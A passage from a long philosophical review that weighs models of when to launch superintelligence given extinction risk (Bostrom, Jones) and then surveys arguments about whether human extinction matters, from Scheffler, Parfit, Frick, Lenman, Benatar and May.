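Most people would also value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom observed that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To account for this, he used a figure from health economics, 0.26, for how quickly extra years lose value, which makes the value of *y* years proportional to *y*^0.74. In the simple gamble, this lowers the break-even risk from 90% to 82% for the man with 15 years left, and from 60% to 49% for the woman with 60 left.

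Even so, 0.26 may be too low for gambles with one's whole life. Someone with that attitude would take a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining years, and few people seem likely to do that. If value rises only with the square root of the number of years, the break-even risks in the simple gamble are 68% and 37%. Some people may not want to live past a certain age. A woman of 30 who expects to reach 80 and does not want to live past 90 can gain at most ten years, so she should accept a risk of no more than 17%.

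Bostrom thought that people who set limits on how long they want to live are mostly picturing illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Surveys on desired lifespan only partly support him, since most people in a French poll turned down a much longer life even with good health guaranteed.

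Waiting can be better than either taking the gamble now or refusing it. Suppose the attempt carries a 20% risk of death today but only a 10% risk in ten years. Anyone who goes ahead today can expect 0.8 × 150, or 120, more years, whatever their age. The woman with 60 years left has perhaps a 1% chance of dying while she waits, so she should wait, because she can then expect about 144 years. The man with 15 years left might have a 30% chance of dying first, so he should go ahead today, because waiting would give him only about 103.

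Bostrom worked out the best date for the whole population. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If only the number of years matters, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should accept a risk of about 19%. If it removes half, they should accept about 3%, because a short wait makes the technology much safer and few people die in the meantime. If it removes only 1%, they should accept 69%, because most of them would die before the technology became much safer.

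The next table gives Bostrom's best launch dates if launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. Each column after the second adds one assumption to those of the column before it.

| Risk removed each year | Only years of life count | 3% discount a year | Life afterwards twice as good | Diminishing value of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Never | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
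| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Assumptions about value hardly matter when safety research progresses quickly, but when it makes no progress, a 3% discount rate is enough to change the answer from launching now to never launching. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The argument for a very risky launch therefore depends on people caring a great deal about centuries they have never planned for, or expecting life after the launch to be much better.

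Bostrom expected research to progress fastest once developers had a system they could test. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He allowed that a breakthrough against ageing from ordinary medicine could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but did not estimate how likely one was. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and did not claim that his models supported any particular policy.

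### Jones on income and longer lives

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) examined a similar choice earlier, but focused mainly on income. In its simple model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The longer the AI runs, the richer people are and the more they have to lose. The planner should stop when the benefit of another year's growth no longer exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of everything people already have.

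Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries a 33% chance that everyone dies. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster as people get richer (a curvature of 2, where log utility has 1), the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of no more than 14%, because rich people already have most of what money can add to a life.

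Longer life does not run into that limit. As Bostrom notes in his review of the literature, Jones found that people should tolerate far greater risks once AI also reduces mortality. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the planner discounts the future at 1% a year. A life is then worth a third more, even if nobody gets richer, so the planner should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%.

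The simple model leaves out economic growth without AI and any chance that AI becomes safer while people wait. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include both. He later found an error in the code for his results on pausing. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

Jones's two papers are consistent with each other. Someone willing to accept a 20% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years gains 140 expected years if safety research cuts that risk to 10%. People who favour the gamble should therefore want to spend more on safety than almost anyone, at least when it causes no delay. They do have reason to resist delay, especially if they are older.

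### Objections to taking the gamble

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery, and nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a planner decide for her. An average across the population also hides a conflict of interest. Suppose launching a superintelligence carries a 70% risk of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 150 more years, so that everyone can expect 45 years on average. That would triple the life expectancy of a man with 15 years left but cut that of a woman with 60 years left by a quarter, and if he launched it, he would be risking her life as well as his own.

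The danger is greater if the people deciding whether to deploy AGI think only of themselves. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting an existential risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a larger risk. He inferred that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, presumably because a selfish developer might deploy sooner once deployment became safer.

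Bostrom replied to his critic that studying a trade-off can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He also stressed that about 170,000 people die every day, and that those who would have lived if superintelligence had come sooner did not agree to the delay. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether killing people who refused the gamble is worse than failing to save people who wanted it. Medical ethics treats it as much worse. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds, even though patients die every day for lack of surgery.

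Concern for friends and family does not clearly change the result. An old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he did not endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, and had set out to see what follows from one view among several. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* includes a rough calculation in which counting the people who would have lived later makes the loss from the Earth's destruction ten million times as great, although it also raises the question of who would be harmed by the loss of future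 lives.

If a 75-year-old woman with 15 years left cared only about her expected years of life, she should accept an 80% chance of human extinction in return for a 20% chance of living to 225. She might refuse because the next 15 years matter to her far more than the 135 after them, or because she wants humanity to continue after she dies.

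## Why humanity's survival may matter to people beyond their own lives

Everyone now alive will die, many of them early and in pain, even if humanity lasts another million years. Extinction seems different because nobody would outlive them, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

Philosophers have given three reasons why humanity's survival might matter to people beyond their own lives. One is that people alive now may need others to live after them for their own activities to have a point. Another is that humanity is valuable in itself. The third is that extinction would prevent future happiness and achievement. Someone can accept all three, but they have different implications for how long humanity needs to last and what is required of people who do not care about its survival.

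### Scheffler's two cases

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) did not believe in life after death. In *The Afterlife*, he used the term "collective afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. To find out how much this matters, he imagined that they would not.

Suppose a woman knows that she will live to a normal age, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler thought that most people in her position would feel "profound dismay". He thought few would dismiss the disaster on the grounds that they would already be dead, or weigh the end of all friendship against the end of all torture before deciding whether to be upset.

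People would also lose interest in much of what they do if they knew humanity was about to end. Someone looking for a cure for cancer knows that success may be decades away, and that most of the people it would help will live after that. If an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, she has little reason to continue her research. The same applies to reforming a legal system or finding ways to make buildings safer in earthquakes. People understandably abandon goals they cannot reach, but cancer researchers carry on even though they already expect to die before anyone finds a cure. Whether their work is worth doing therefore depends on other people's survival rather than their own.

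In the doomsday case, everyone the woman loves who is still alive a month after her death will die suddenly, and that alone would horrify her, even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years but everyone can live out a normal life. If people would still be horrified in this case, the reason cannot be that anyone will die too soon.

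In the infertility case, nations and traditions would still die out, and people who had hoped for children would have to give up that hope. The case also adds a new fear, that the youngest people would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. Scheffler replied that robots could do the nursing, but he did not believe this would leave people calm about the end of humanity.

In James's novel, people lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler supposed only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He called this the afterlife conjecture, and he allowed exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendships would probably still matter. People might also still care about games, because goals such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly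 square were already pointless.

### What Scheffler concluded

Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, yet hardly anyone gives up on work or politics because of it, and world leaders don't treat it as a crisis. But according to Scheffler's conjecture, people would give up on a great deal if they learned that nobody would come after them. He concluded that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of the people they love, because more of what they care about depends on it.

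It is easy to overstate how much humanity's survival matters to people. Scheffler expressly denied that people are generally less concerned about their own survival than about humanity's, although Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, took him to be suggesting that humanity's future is what matters to people most. A man might see no point in his life's work without future generations and still push past strangers to reach a lifeboat.

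Scheffler described a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving him, and living longer as the only person on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but admitted that this was mainly because a life without other people would be worth little to him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a harder version, in which a person can live to old age among other people, but humanity perishes when she does. It is much less obvious that many people would choose to die early in this case, and those who did would need a reason other than loneliness.

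People might need humanity to have a future, or only to believe that it does. Scheffler imagined a drug that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that others would live after them. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but he thought nobody would consider it as good as a real future. People therefore seem to think that the value of what they do depends on what actually happens later. They could be wrong. Scheffler thought they would be right about cancer research, but was less sure about scholarship, such as a historian's planned research on Bulgarian military history.

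Scheffler also thought his cases showed that people are less egoistic than they suppose. Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures for Boston Review, reported an objection from the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt. If the end of humanity would make people's own lives purposeless, they have a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen. Scheffler replied that it mattered little whether this was called "egoism". The distinction matters in practice, though, because the selfish reason may cover only the next few generations. Johnston noted that from a selfish standpoint, even horrible global warming may be acceptable if it comes late enough.

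### Whether the comparison is fair

Scheffler compared people's longstanding knowledge that they will die with sudden news that humanity will end. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, objected that the fair comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learn that they are going to die. An immortal who had planned to record the extinction of every star would have to give up that plan. Mortals choose projects that fit into a lifetime or that others can take over, so it is unsurprising that knowing they will die doesn't undermine those projects.

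Scheffler had considered a similar reply, that the people in James's novel may despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, and that people who had always known they were the last generation would cope as well as people do now. He thought it at least as plausible that such people would never have had any confidence in the value of their activities. This is only a guess, and Altshuler's argument suggests another, that they might train as nurses instead of cancer researchers and build their lives around things they could finish.

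Another objection, from Johnston, is that nothing anyone values could exist without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to people than their children do. Scheffler had partly anticipated this in his lectures by discussing oxygen. Without oxygen, people would stop caring about things because they would be dead, whereas they would see the end of humanity as a reason to care less and would also mind it for its own sake. This distinguishes the collective afterlife from oxygen and the Big Bang, but it does not show that future strangers matter more than the people one loves.

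To compare concern for loved ones with concern for humanity's survival more evenly, Johnston imagined that everyone a person cares about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. She can free them to live out their natural lives, but if she does, a machine will wipe out humanity after the last of them has died. Many people would presumably free them. Others might refuse simply because future strangers are so numerous, so Johnston tried to make the two groups equal in size. He then did not know what he would choose, and suspected that any prediction he made would flatter him.

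The same doubt affects all of Scheffler's evidence, which consists of imagined reactions. He admitted that such conjectures are unreliable and impossible to verify. No experimenter could ethically convince people that humanity was about to end, and a survey would only collect more predictions. People who already expect extinction may offer indirect evidence. If the conjecture is right, those among the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who think AI will end humanity soon should be losing interest in their careers and causes. The poll did not ask about this, but such a loss of interest among a large group of voters would be hard to miss. The conjecture therefore looks too gloomy, unless few of these voters expect extinction soon or believe in it firmly.

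### The Ponzi objection

Humanity will eventually end, if only because the universe will become unable to support life. Scheffler recalled a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because this won't happen for billions of years. But if the imminent end of everything would make homework pointless, it is not clear why a distant end doesn't.

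Johnston turned this into an argument. If a life can be worthwhile only when worthwhile lives come after it, then the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, because nobody follows them. The lives of the generation before are then not worthwhile either, nor are those of any earlier generation. Human life would resemble a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor relies on money from later ones, and lives could be worthwhile only if humanity never ended.

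Johnston was unsure whether Scheffler held the assumption that leads to this result. Scheffler had said that humanity needs a future, which is weaker than saying that later lives must be worthwhile. But Johnston doubted that anyone could accept only the weaker claim, because a future in which people did nothing except take part in reality television seemed to him at least as demoralising as no future at all.

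Scheffler thought people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after they die, but not forever. He was not sure they had a reason for setting the limit there, and guessed that they don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

A better reply is available if some things are good whatever happens later. Johnston mentioned food, music, conversation and helping people who are in distress now. Suppose that half the value of a generation's lives stands on its own, and the other half depends on how worthwhile the next generation's lives are. If *v* is the value of one generation's lives on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is the value of the next generation's, then

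*v = ½ + ½w*

The last generation scores 0.5, the one before it 0.75 and the one before that 0.875. Ten generations before the end, the score is above 0.999. The figure of one half is arbitrary, but any fixed share less than the whole gives the same pattern, though the scores approach 1 more slowly if the share is large. A near end therefore matters a great deal and a distant one hardly at all, which is how most people seem to feel, and a distant end gives Alvy little reason to skip his homework. But this also means the dependence Scheffler described gives people a strong reason to want humanity to last another few centuries and almost no reason to want it to last another million years.

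### A good ending, and other things to do

People might also be dismayed by how humanity ends. The philosopher Jens Johansson suggested that Scheffler had underestimated the importance of a good ending. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, it would leave diseases uncured and quarrels unresolved. Someone could find that dreadful without wanting humanity to go on indefinitely. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman added that working towards a good ending might be one of the things worth doing in humanity's last years.

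Timmerman mainly asked how people ought to react, not how they would. He imagined an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The sculpture was always going to melt by dawn, and the same guests will enjoy it just as much, so it would seem a mistake for her to think her work less worthwhile than before.

A young cancer researcher is in a worse position, because her work really has lost much of its value. Timmerman argued that she could make up for this by doing something else, provided that society did not collapse and she had many years left. Most people already work mainly for the benefit of people now alive, and the crisis would create new work for therapists and career advisers. Nobody would need to save resources for later generations. Above all, many people would still be desperately poor, and Timmerman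 thought that someone with a moderate income could save hundreds of lives by giving to effective charities. If she had not become a researcher, by contrast, another scientist would have filled her post and done much the same work.

The point about poverty is the strongest, though it works better in the infertility case than in the doomsday case. A child the researcher saved from malaria in the infertile world could live to 80, but an asteroid that struck a month after the researcher's death might kill that child at 40. Timmerman accepted that useful work would also run out as the population shrank. His argument is therefore persuasive for most people alive when the news arrives, but much less so for the last few.

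Suppose astronomers are confident that intelligent creatures with good lives are about to appear on another planet, and then discover that a black hole will destroy the planet first. Some regret seems right, although no existing person is worse off. Timmerman thought the end of humanity called for the same kind of regret, even if everyone then alive found other worthwhile things to do.

### Living on through other people

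Altshuler agreed that much of what people do depends on humanity having a future, but he thought this was largely because they want to survive. People try to leave something of themselves behind, such as children, works of art or friends' memories of them. Altshuler drew on the British philosopher Derek Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. On this view, a chain of memories, intentions and other mental links connects a woman today with herself in ten years' time. Death breaks the most direct links, but she partly survives for as long as other people remember her and act on her advice.

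Altshuler's appeal to the wish to survive fits a novelist who writes for posterity. It seems less true of a cancer researcher who would be just as happy if a rival found the cure after her death. Altshuler allowed that people may have other reasons for caring about humanity's future, and concluded only that the wish to survive plays a significant role. That claim is hard to deny, but it is compatible with much of what Scheffler said.

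### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considered a reason that does not depend on anyone's projects. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. People already think this way about other things. Someone who values the Great Barrier Reef wants that reef to survive, whether or not she will ever dive there.

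Frick contrasted this with the view that humanity should survive because people have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The two views differ over whether it is good to create more people. Many philosophers accept the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. It explains why a couple who decide against having a child do nothing wrong, even if the child would have been happy. Someone who accepts this intuition would still have a reason to mind an end to births if they valued humanity for its own sake. A person who values tigers has a reason to stop them dying out, but no reason to create as many as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that a population of ten billion is better than one of eight billion.

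The intuition of neutrality has a problem of its own, which the philosopher John Broome called greediness. Suppose a policy makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and also leads to a million extra births. Harming people is bad and adding people is neutral, so the policy should be bad overall. But if "neutral" means that the larger population can't be ranked precisely against the smaller one, we may be unable to say that the policy made things worse, and the neutral births would then offset a real harm. Valuing humanity for its own sake does not solve this problem, but people can object to extinction on that ground without solving it.

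It is less clear what would count as preserving humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the concept, notes that Frick raised this question at the end of his article without giving a positive answer. A few thousand people on one island could keep the species alive for a million years, but most people would consider this a poor form of survival. Scheffler asked whether people would be consoled if a new species of intelligent, non-human persons appeared just as humans died out. He thought they might be, but doubted that this would seem as good as human survival. Someone who valued humanity only for its art, science and moral sense would have less reason to object to the replacement.

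Valuing something also doesn't always mean wanting it to last as long as possible. Scheffler thought that valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it were almost conceptually connected, but readers who love a novel don't want its author to keep adding chapters. If humanity is more like a novel than a coral reef, someone could value it highly and still accept that it should end well at some point, though that would hardly be a reason to accept its ending this century.

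### The lost future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, a prediction psychologists have since tested. But he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

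If only deaths counted, Parfit would be wrong to see a greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the smaller war. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 99% of them, or 7.92 billion, and the larger war would kill the remaining 80 million as well. But after the smaller war, those 80 million survivors could rebuild. Parfit pointed out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. The larger war would therefore prevent what may be nearly all of civilised history.

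A much more cautious assumption is that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. That makes 100 trillion future lives, more than 12,000 times the number of people the smaller war would kill. Even if preventing a life were only a thousandth as bad as ending one, losing those future lives would be as bad as 100 billion deaths. If preventing a life is not bad at all, the happiness of future people has no bearing on the comparison.

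On the figures above, Parfit's ranking also requires that the survivors be more likely than not to recover. If they had only a one in three chance, the war that killed 99% of people would destroy two thirds of the expected future, so the difference between peace and that war would be greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

Parfit based his case both on happiness and on what humanity might achieve in science, the arts and moral progress towards a just world community. People who doubted that more happiness makes the world better could still care about losing those achievements. They could therefore accept his ranking while thinking that a couple have no reason to bring a happy child into the world.

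Toby Ord restated the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), emphasising how young humanity is and how much it could still do, on Earth and perhaps beyond. His argument therefore also covers the permanent disasters short of extinction in Bostrom's definition. Ord also argued from what people owe the past. Each generation inherits farming, medicine and institutions from people it cannot repay, and he thought it could honour the debt by passing these on. He also suggested that humanity's survival may matter more if there is no other intelligent life in the universe.

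The argument assumes that the future would be good on the whole. The philosopher Toby Handfield thought that impartial reasons for prolonging the species would probably give way in time to impartial reasons for ending it sooner. In his view, the most important reasons for continuing are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Those generations may face a tragic choice between what they owe to the people and projects they love and an impartial duty to end the species.

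### Someone with no children and no interest in the far future

A woman of 50 with no children might not care what happens after 2100. Scheffler would ask her to consider what she already cares about. If she edits a dictionary, or sings in a choir that has performed since 1890, she probably assumes that others will carry on after her. He deliberately kept children out of the centre of his argument because friends and communities can also give people a sense of having a place in the future. He described helping later generations as more a welcome opportunity than a burdensome obligation. But if the woman lives for good food and card games, she can accept most of what he says and still have little reason to prevent an extinction that comes after she and her friends have died.

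On the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, a person who doesn't care whether humanity survives still has a duty to help preserve it, just as someone bored by paintings should still not let the Louvre burn down. She need not have children herself if enough other people do, but she should be willing to give up something to keep humanity going. How much is hard to say, because saying that something is valuable does not settle how to weigh it against everything else.

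The lost-future argument could give her a much stronger reason to vote. A one in ten million chance of deciding an election is worth about a twentieth of a cent to a selfish voter. But if the winner's policy cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that same chance would save 10,000 of those 100 trillion future lives in expectation. She does not have to feel anything for these future people, just as a surgeon does not have to be fond of her patients. However, the surgeon's patients are worse off if she stays at home, whereas if the woman does not vote and humanity dies out, it is much harder to say who is worse off for never having been born.

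## The case that human extinction need not be a great loss

If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so it is hard to say that they have lost anything. Some philosophers conclude that extinction is bad only for the people alive when it happens. Others argue that the world would be better without human beings, or with something else in their place.

### Whom extinction wrongs

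The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approached the question through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it would make the world worse in general.

In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

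1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or an early death.
4. It would traumatise people psychologically.

She argued that contractualism allows people to object to extinction only because it causes pain or early death, or psychological trauma. People who are never conceived cannot object, and nobody has made them worse off. The end of civilisation may be a loss to the world, but the world cannot object either. A living person can complain that her work has lost its point because nobody will carry it on, but that complaint is about how the news affects her, so it counts as trauma.

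A nuclear war that killed everyone would therefore be wrong for the same reason as one that killed half of humanity. A government that secretly sterilised its citizens would also wrong them, since many want children. But if everyone now alive freely decided against having children, built enough machines to nurse the last of them, and didn't mind being among the last, nobody would die early or despair. Nobody would then have an objection, so on this view they would do nothing wrong.

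In practice, someone would mind. A woman who longs for humanity to continue has a complaint if everyone else stops having children. But to satisfy her, other people would have to bear and raise children they don't want. That is a heavier burden than her disappointment, so they could reasonably reject a principle that required this of them.

This seems right about what people owe one another, but something can be bad without wronging anyone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every animal and plant he could reach. The man wrongs no other person, because no one else is left, yet most people think he acts badly. Contractualists can agree, because Scanlon meant the theory to cover only duties to others. So even if a voluntary end to births wrongs nobody, it could still be terrible, as it would be if Frick is right that humanity is valuable for its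 own sake.

Another reply is that people can benefit from being brought into existence. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva, 2015) discusses the philosopher Jeff McMahan's proposal that a good life benefits the person who has it, even though she would not have been worse off without it. If so, extinction prevents an enormous number of benefits. McMahan did not think this gives unborn people a complaint. He called their absence an impersonal loss, and contractualism excludes impersonal reasons. Treating the loss as a complaint would mean saying that a couple who decide against having a child have done something to that child, and few people believe this.

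Da Silva accepted that the absence of future lives would be a loss, but argued that large enough gains to people now alive could make up for it. This must be true in principle if only the total amount of good in people's lives matters. But if extinction would prevent 100 trillion good lives, each of the eight billion people now alive would need to gain as much good as 12,500 good lives contain.

### Whether it matters when humanity ends

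Handfield, in *A good exit*, points out that because humanity cannot last forever, the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) observed that whenever humanity ends, some generation will have to be the last, and its members will see their projects cut short. He thought that, from an impersonal standpoint, the date of these evils makes "no very obvious difference", because nobody can prevent them altogether.

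Lenman did not think people should therefore stop caring. He compared their dismay at the thought of imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned to have children and discover that they cannot. The couple's grief is reasonable even if they don't believe the world needs their children. In the same way, people alive now can want successors for their own sake, and so can people in the year 5000.

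Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, agreed about the impersonal standpoint and doubted that the personal reasons are strong. He compared wanting to leave an everlasting mark to wanting to jump to the moon, and thought people should give up the ambition. Someone who delivers the mail or cares for hospital patients probably doesn't mind whether any trace of her work remains in a thousand years.

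Trisel also quoted the economist Lester Thurow. A speaker had compared the Earth's 4.5 billion years to one trip around the world by plane, and Thurow responded that he did not care whether humanity stayed aboard for another eight feet or another three times around the Earth. On that scale, eight feet is about 270 years and three circuits are 13.5 billion. Many people might see no meaningful difference between 13 billion years and one billion, but an end in 270 years is different because it is only nine or ten generations away, and many of the institutions they belong to are older than that.

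The same argument looks much weaker when applied to a single life. Everyone dies sometime, but that doesn't mean it makes no difference whether a woman dies at 20 or at 85. If dying is painful and frightening, she has to go through it once either way, but dying later gives her 65 more years of life. Lenman similarly counts the evils of humanity's end and leaves out whatever good comes before it.

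Lenman answers that the extra 65 years are good for the woman, who exists in either case, whereas most of the people who would live in humanity's extra centuries would otherwise never exist. This difference is real, but it means that the inevitability of extinction contributes little to his argument. The argument depends on the claim that additional happy lives do not make the world better. That claim could support Lenman's conclusion even if the universe were going to last forever, and without it, the fact that humanity will end eventually is no reason for reassurance.

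Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, made a related criticism, mainly of Scheffler, though he thought it applied to Lenman too. On one view of value, time is just a medium in which good things can happen. People who hold this view and judge everything impersonally by its consequences have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues as people who care about their own successors. But they would also care what the extra centuries were like. If a ruined environment left later generations with lives barely worth living, their misery would count against continuing.

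Even if extinction is bad only because it harms the people alive at the time, its timing could matter. Far more people would suffer if humanity ended with a population of eight billion than if it had already dwindled peacefully to eight million.

Handfield noticed that reasons based on the interests of particular people always favour continuing the human race. Suppose humanity could end with one generation or with the next. The earlier generation is better off if someone comes after it. The later generation then has the misfortune of being the last, but its members can't complain of the delay, because they would not otherwise have existed. The same reasoning applies to each later generation for as long as the planet is habitable.

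This reasoning takes no account of how later generations live, so it could support adding a generation whose lives were wretched. To rule this out, Handfield assumed that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it is sufficiently well off, and better for it not to exist if everyone is sufficiently badly off. Together, these modest assumptions imply that later extinction can be impartially better or worse, depending on how well off the additional people would be.

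### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks that no human life is good enough to be worth starting. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argued that coming into existence always harms the person who does so, and that it would be better if humanity died out. His main argument compares a person's existence with her never existing:

| | She exists | She never exists |
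|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

A person who exists has pain, which is worse than having none. She also has pleasure, but on Benatar's view this is no advantage over never existing, because there would have been nobody to miss it. Existence therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage to offset it, however much pleasure it brings. Even a long and delightful life with a single pinprick of pain would have been better not to start.

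Benatar supported the asymmetry by pointing to things most people believe. A couple who know that their child would live in agony have a duty not to conceive it, but a couple whose child would be happy have no duty to conceive it. People are sad to hear of suffering on a distant island, but nobody is sad that an uninhabited island lacks happy islanders.

Benatar also imagined two men, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy could not recover quickly, but he never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off for lacking it. Benatar thought that pleasure is likewise good for people who exist, but that its absence is no loss to those who do not.

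The main objection is that the right-hand column of the table uses two different standards. It is puzzling how the absence of a person's pain can be good if she never exists. Benatar answered that it is good judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But judged by those same interests, the absence of her pleasure is bad. If her interests don't count because she never exists, the absence of her pain is not good either. Whichever standard is used, it applies equally to pain and pleasure, so a life with enough pleasure can be worth starting.

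Benatar could reply that without the asymmetry, it is hard to explain why people have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. But contractualists have a simpler explanation, which is that a miserable child can complain about being created, while nobody exists to complain when a happy child is never conceived. This explanation does not assume that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it.

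The example of Sick and Healthy is not convincing either. A quick recovery is useful only to someone who is ill, so Healthy has no use for it. But pleasure is more than a cure, since people enjoy music even when nothing was wrong with them before it began.

Benatar also argues, without relying on the asymmetry, that most people think their lives are much better than they are, because they forget bad experiences, get used to hardship and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. He may be right about these biases, but they would have to be very large to show that nearly everyone who is glad to be alive is mistaken.

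Trisel replied to an earlier pessimist, Arthur Schopenhauer, that if everyone wished they had never been born, there would be many more suicides. This objection would not trouble Benatar, who distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. He thinks death is usually bad for people, which is one reason they would have been better off never being born. It is also why he objects to killing people and wants humanity to end through a gradual fall in births. He accepts that the last generation would suffer, but thinks some generation will eventually have to, and that ending sooner would spare everyone who would otherwise be born before then.

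### What humans do to other animals

In "Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?", a December 2018 essay in the *New York Times*, the American philosopher Todd May suggested that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He meant tragedy in the theatrical sense, in which a worthy character brings about his own downfall by doing wrong. In May's view, humanity does wrong by changing the climate on which other animals' ecosystems depend, taking over their habitats, and breeding huge numbers of them for short, miserable lives on factory farms. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive.

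May admitted that animals also kill one another, but thought that no other species does so much damage. He also recognised that without human beings there would be no science or literature, and nobody to appreciate what earlier people had made. To test how much this should count, he asked how many innocent people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thought that even one would be too many. If saving Shakespeare's works does not justify sacrificing one human life, he saw no good reason to think that it justifies an immense amount of animal suffering.

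May was more cautious about what anyone should do. He argued that asking people who are already alive to die would cause great suffering because they have a lot to lose, while preventing future people from existing would take nothing from those people. He did not claim to be sure that extinction would make the world better, only that it might well do so.

People could close factory farms without dying out, so May's argument is only as strong as the prediction that they won't. We can infer little about the next million years from a prediction about the next fifty. The argument is still serious for someone who thinks that the suffering is vast and sees little sign of reform.

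It is also uncertain whether other animals would be better off overall if humans disappeared. Trisel cites the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought that the well-being of the Earth's "community of life" would probably improve. Taylor meant the integrity of the biosphere, and by that measure a forest growing over an abandoned city is a clear gain. But May was concerned with suffering. Most fish and frogs die soon after hatching, many of them starved or eaten, so more wildlife might mean more suffering. Presumably only humans, or something they have built, would ever find a safe way to reduce it.

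### Replacing humanity with AI

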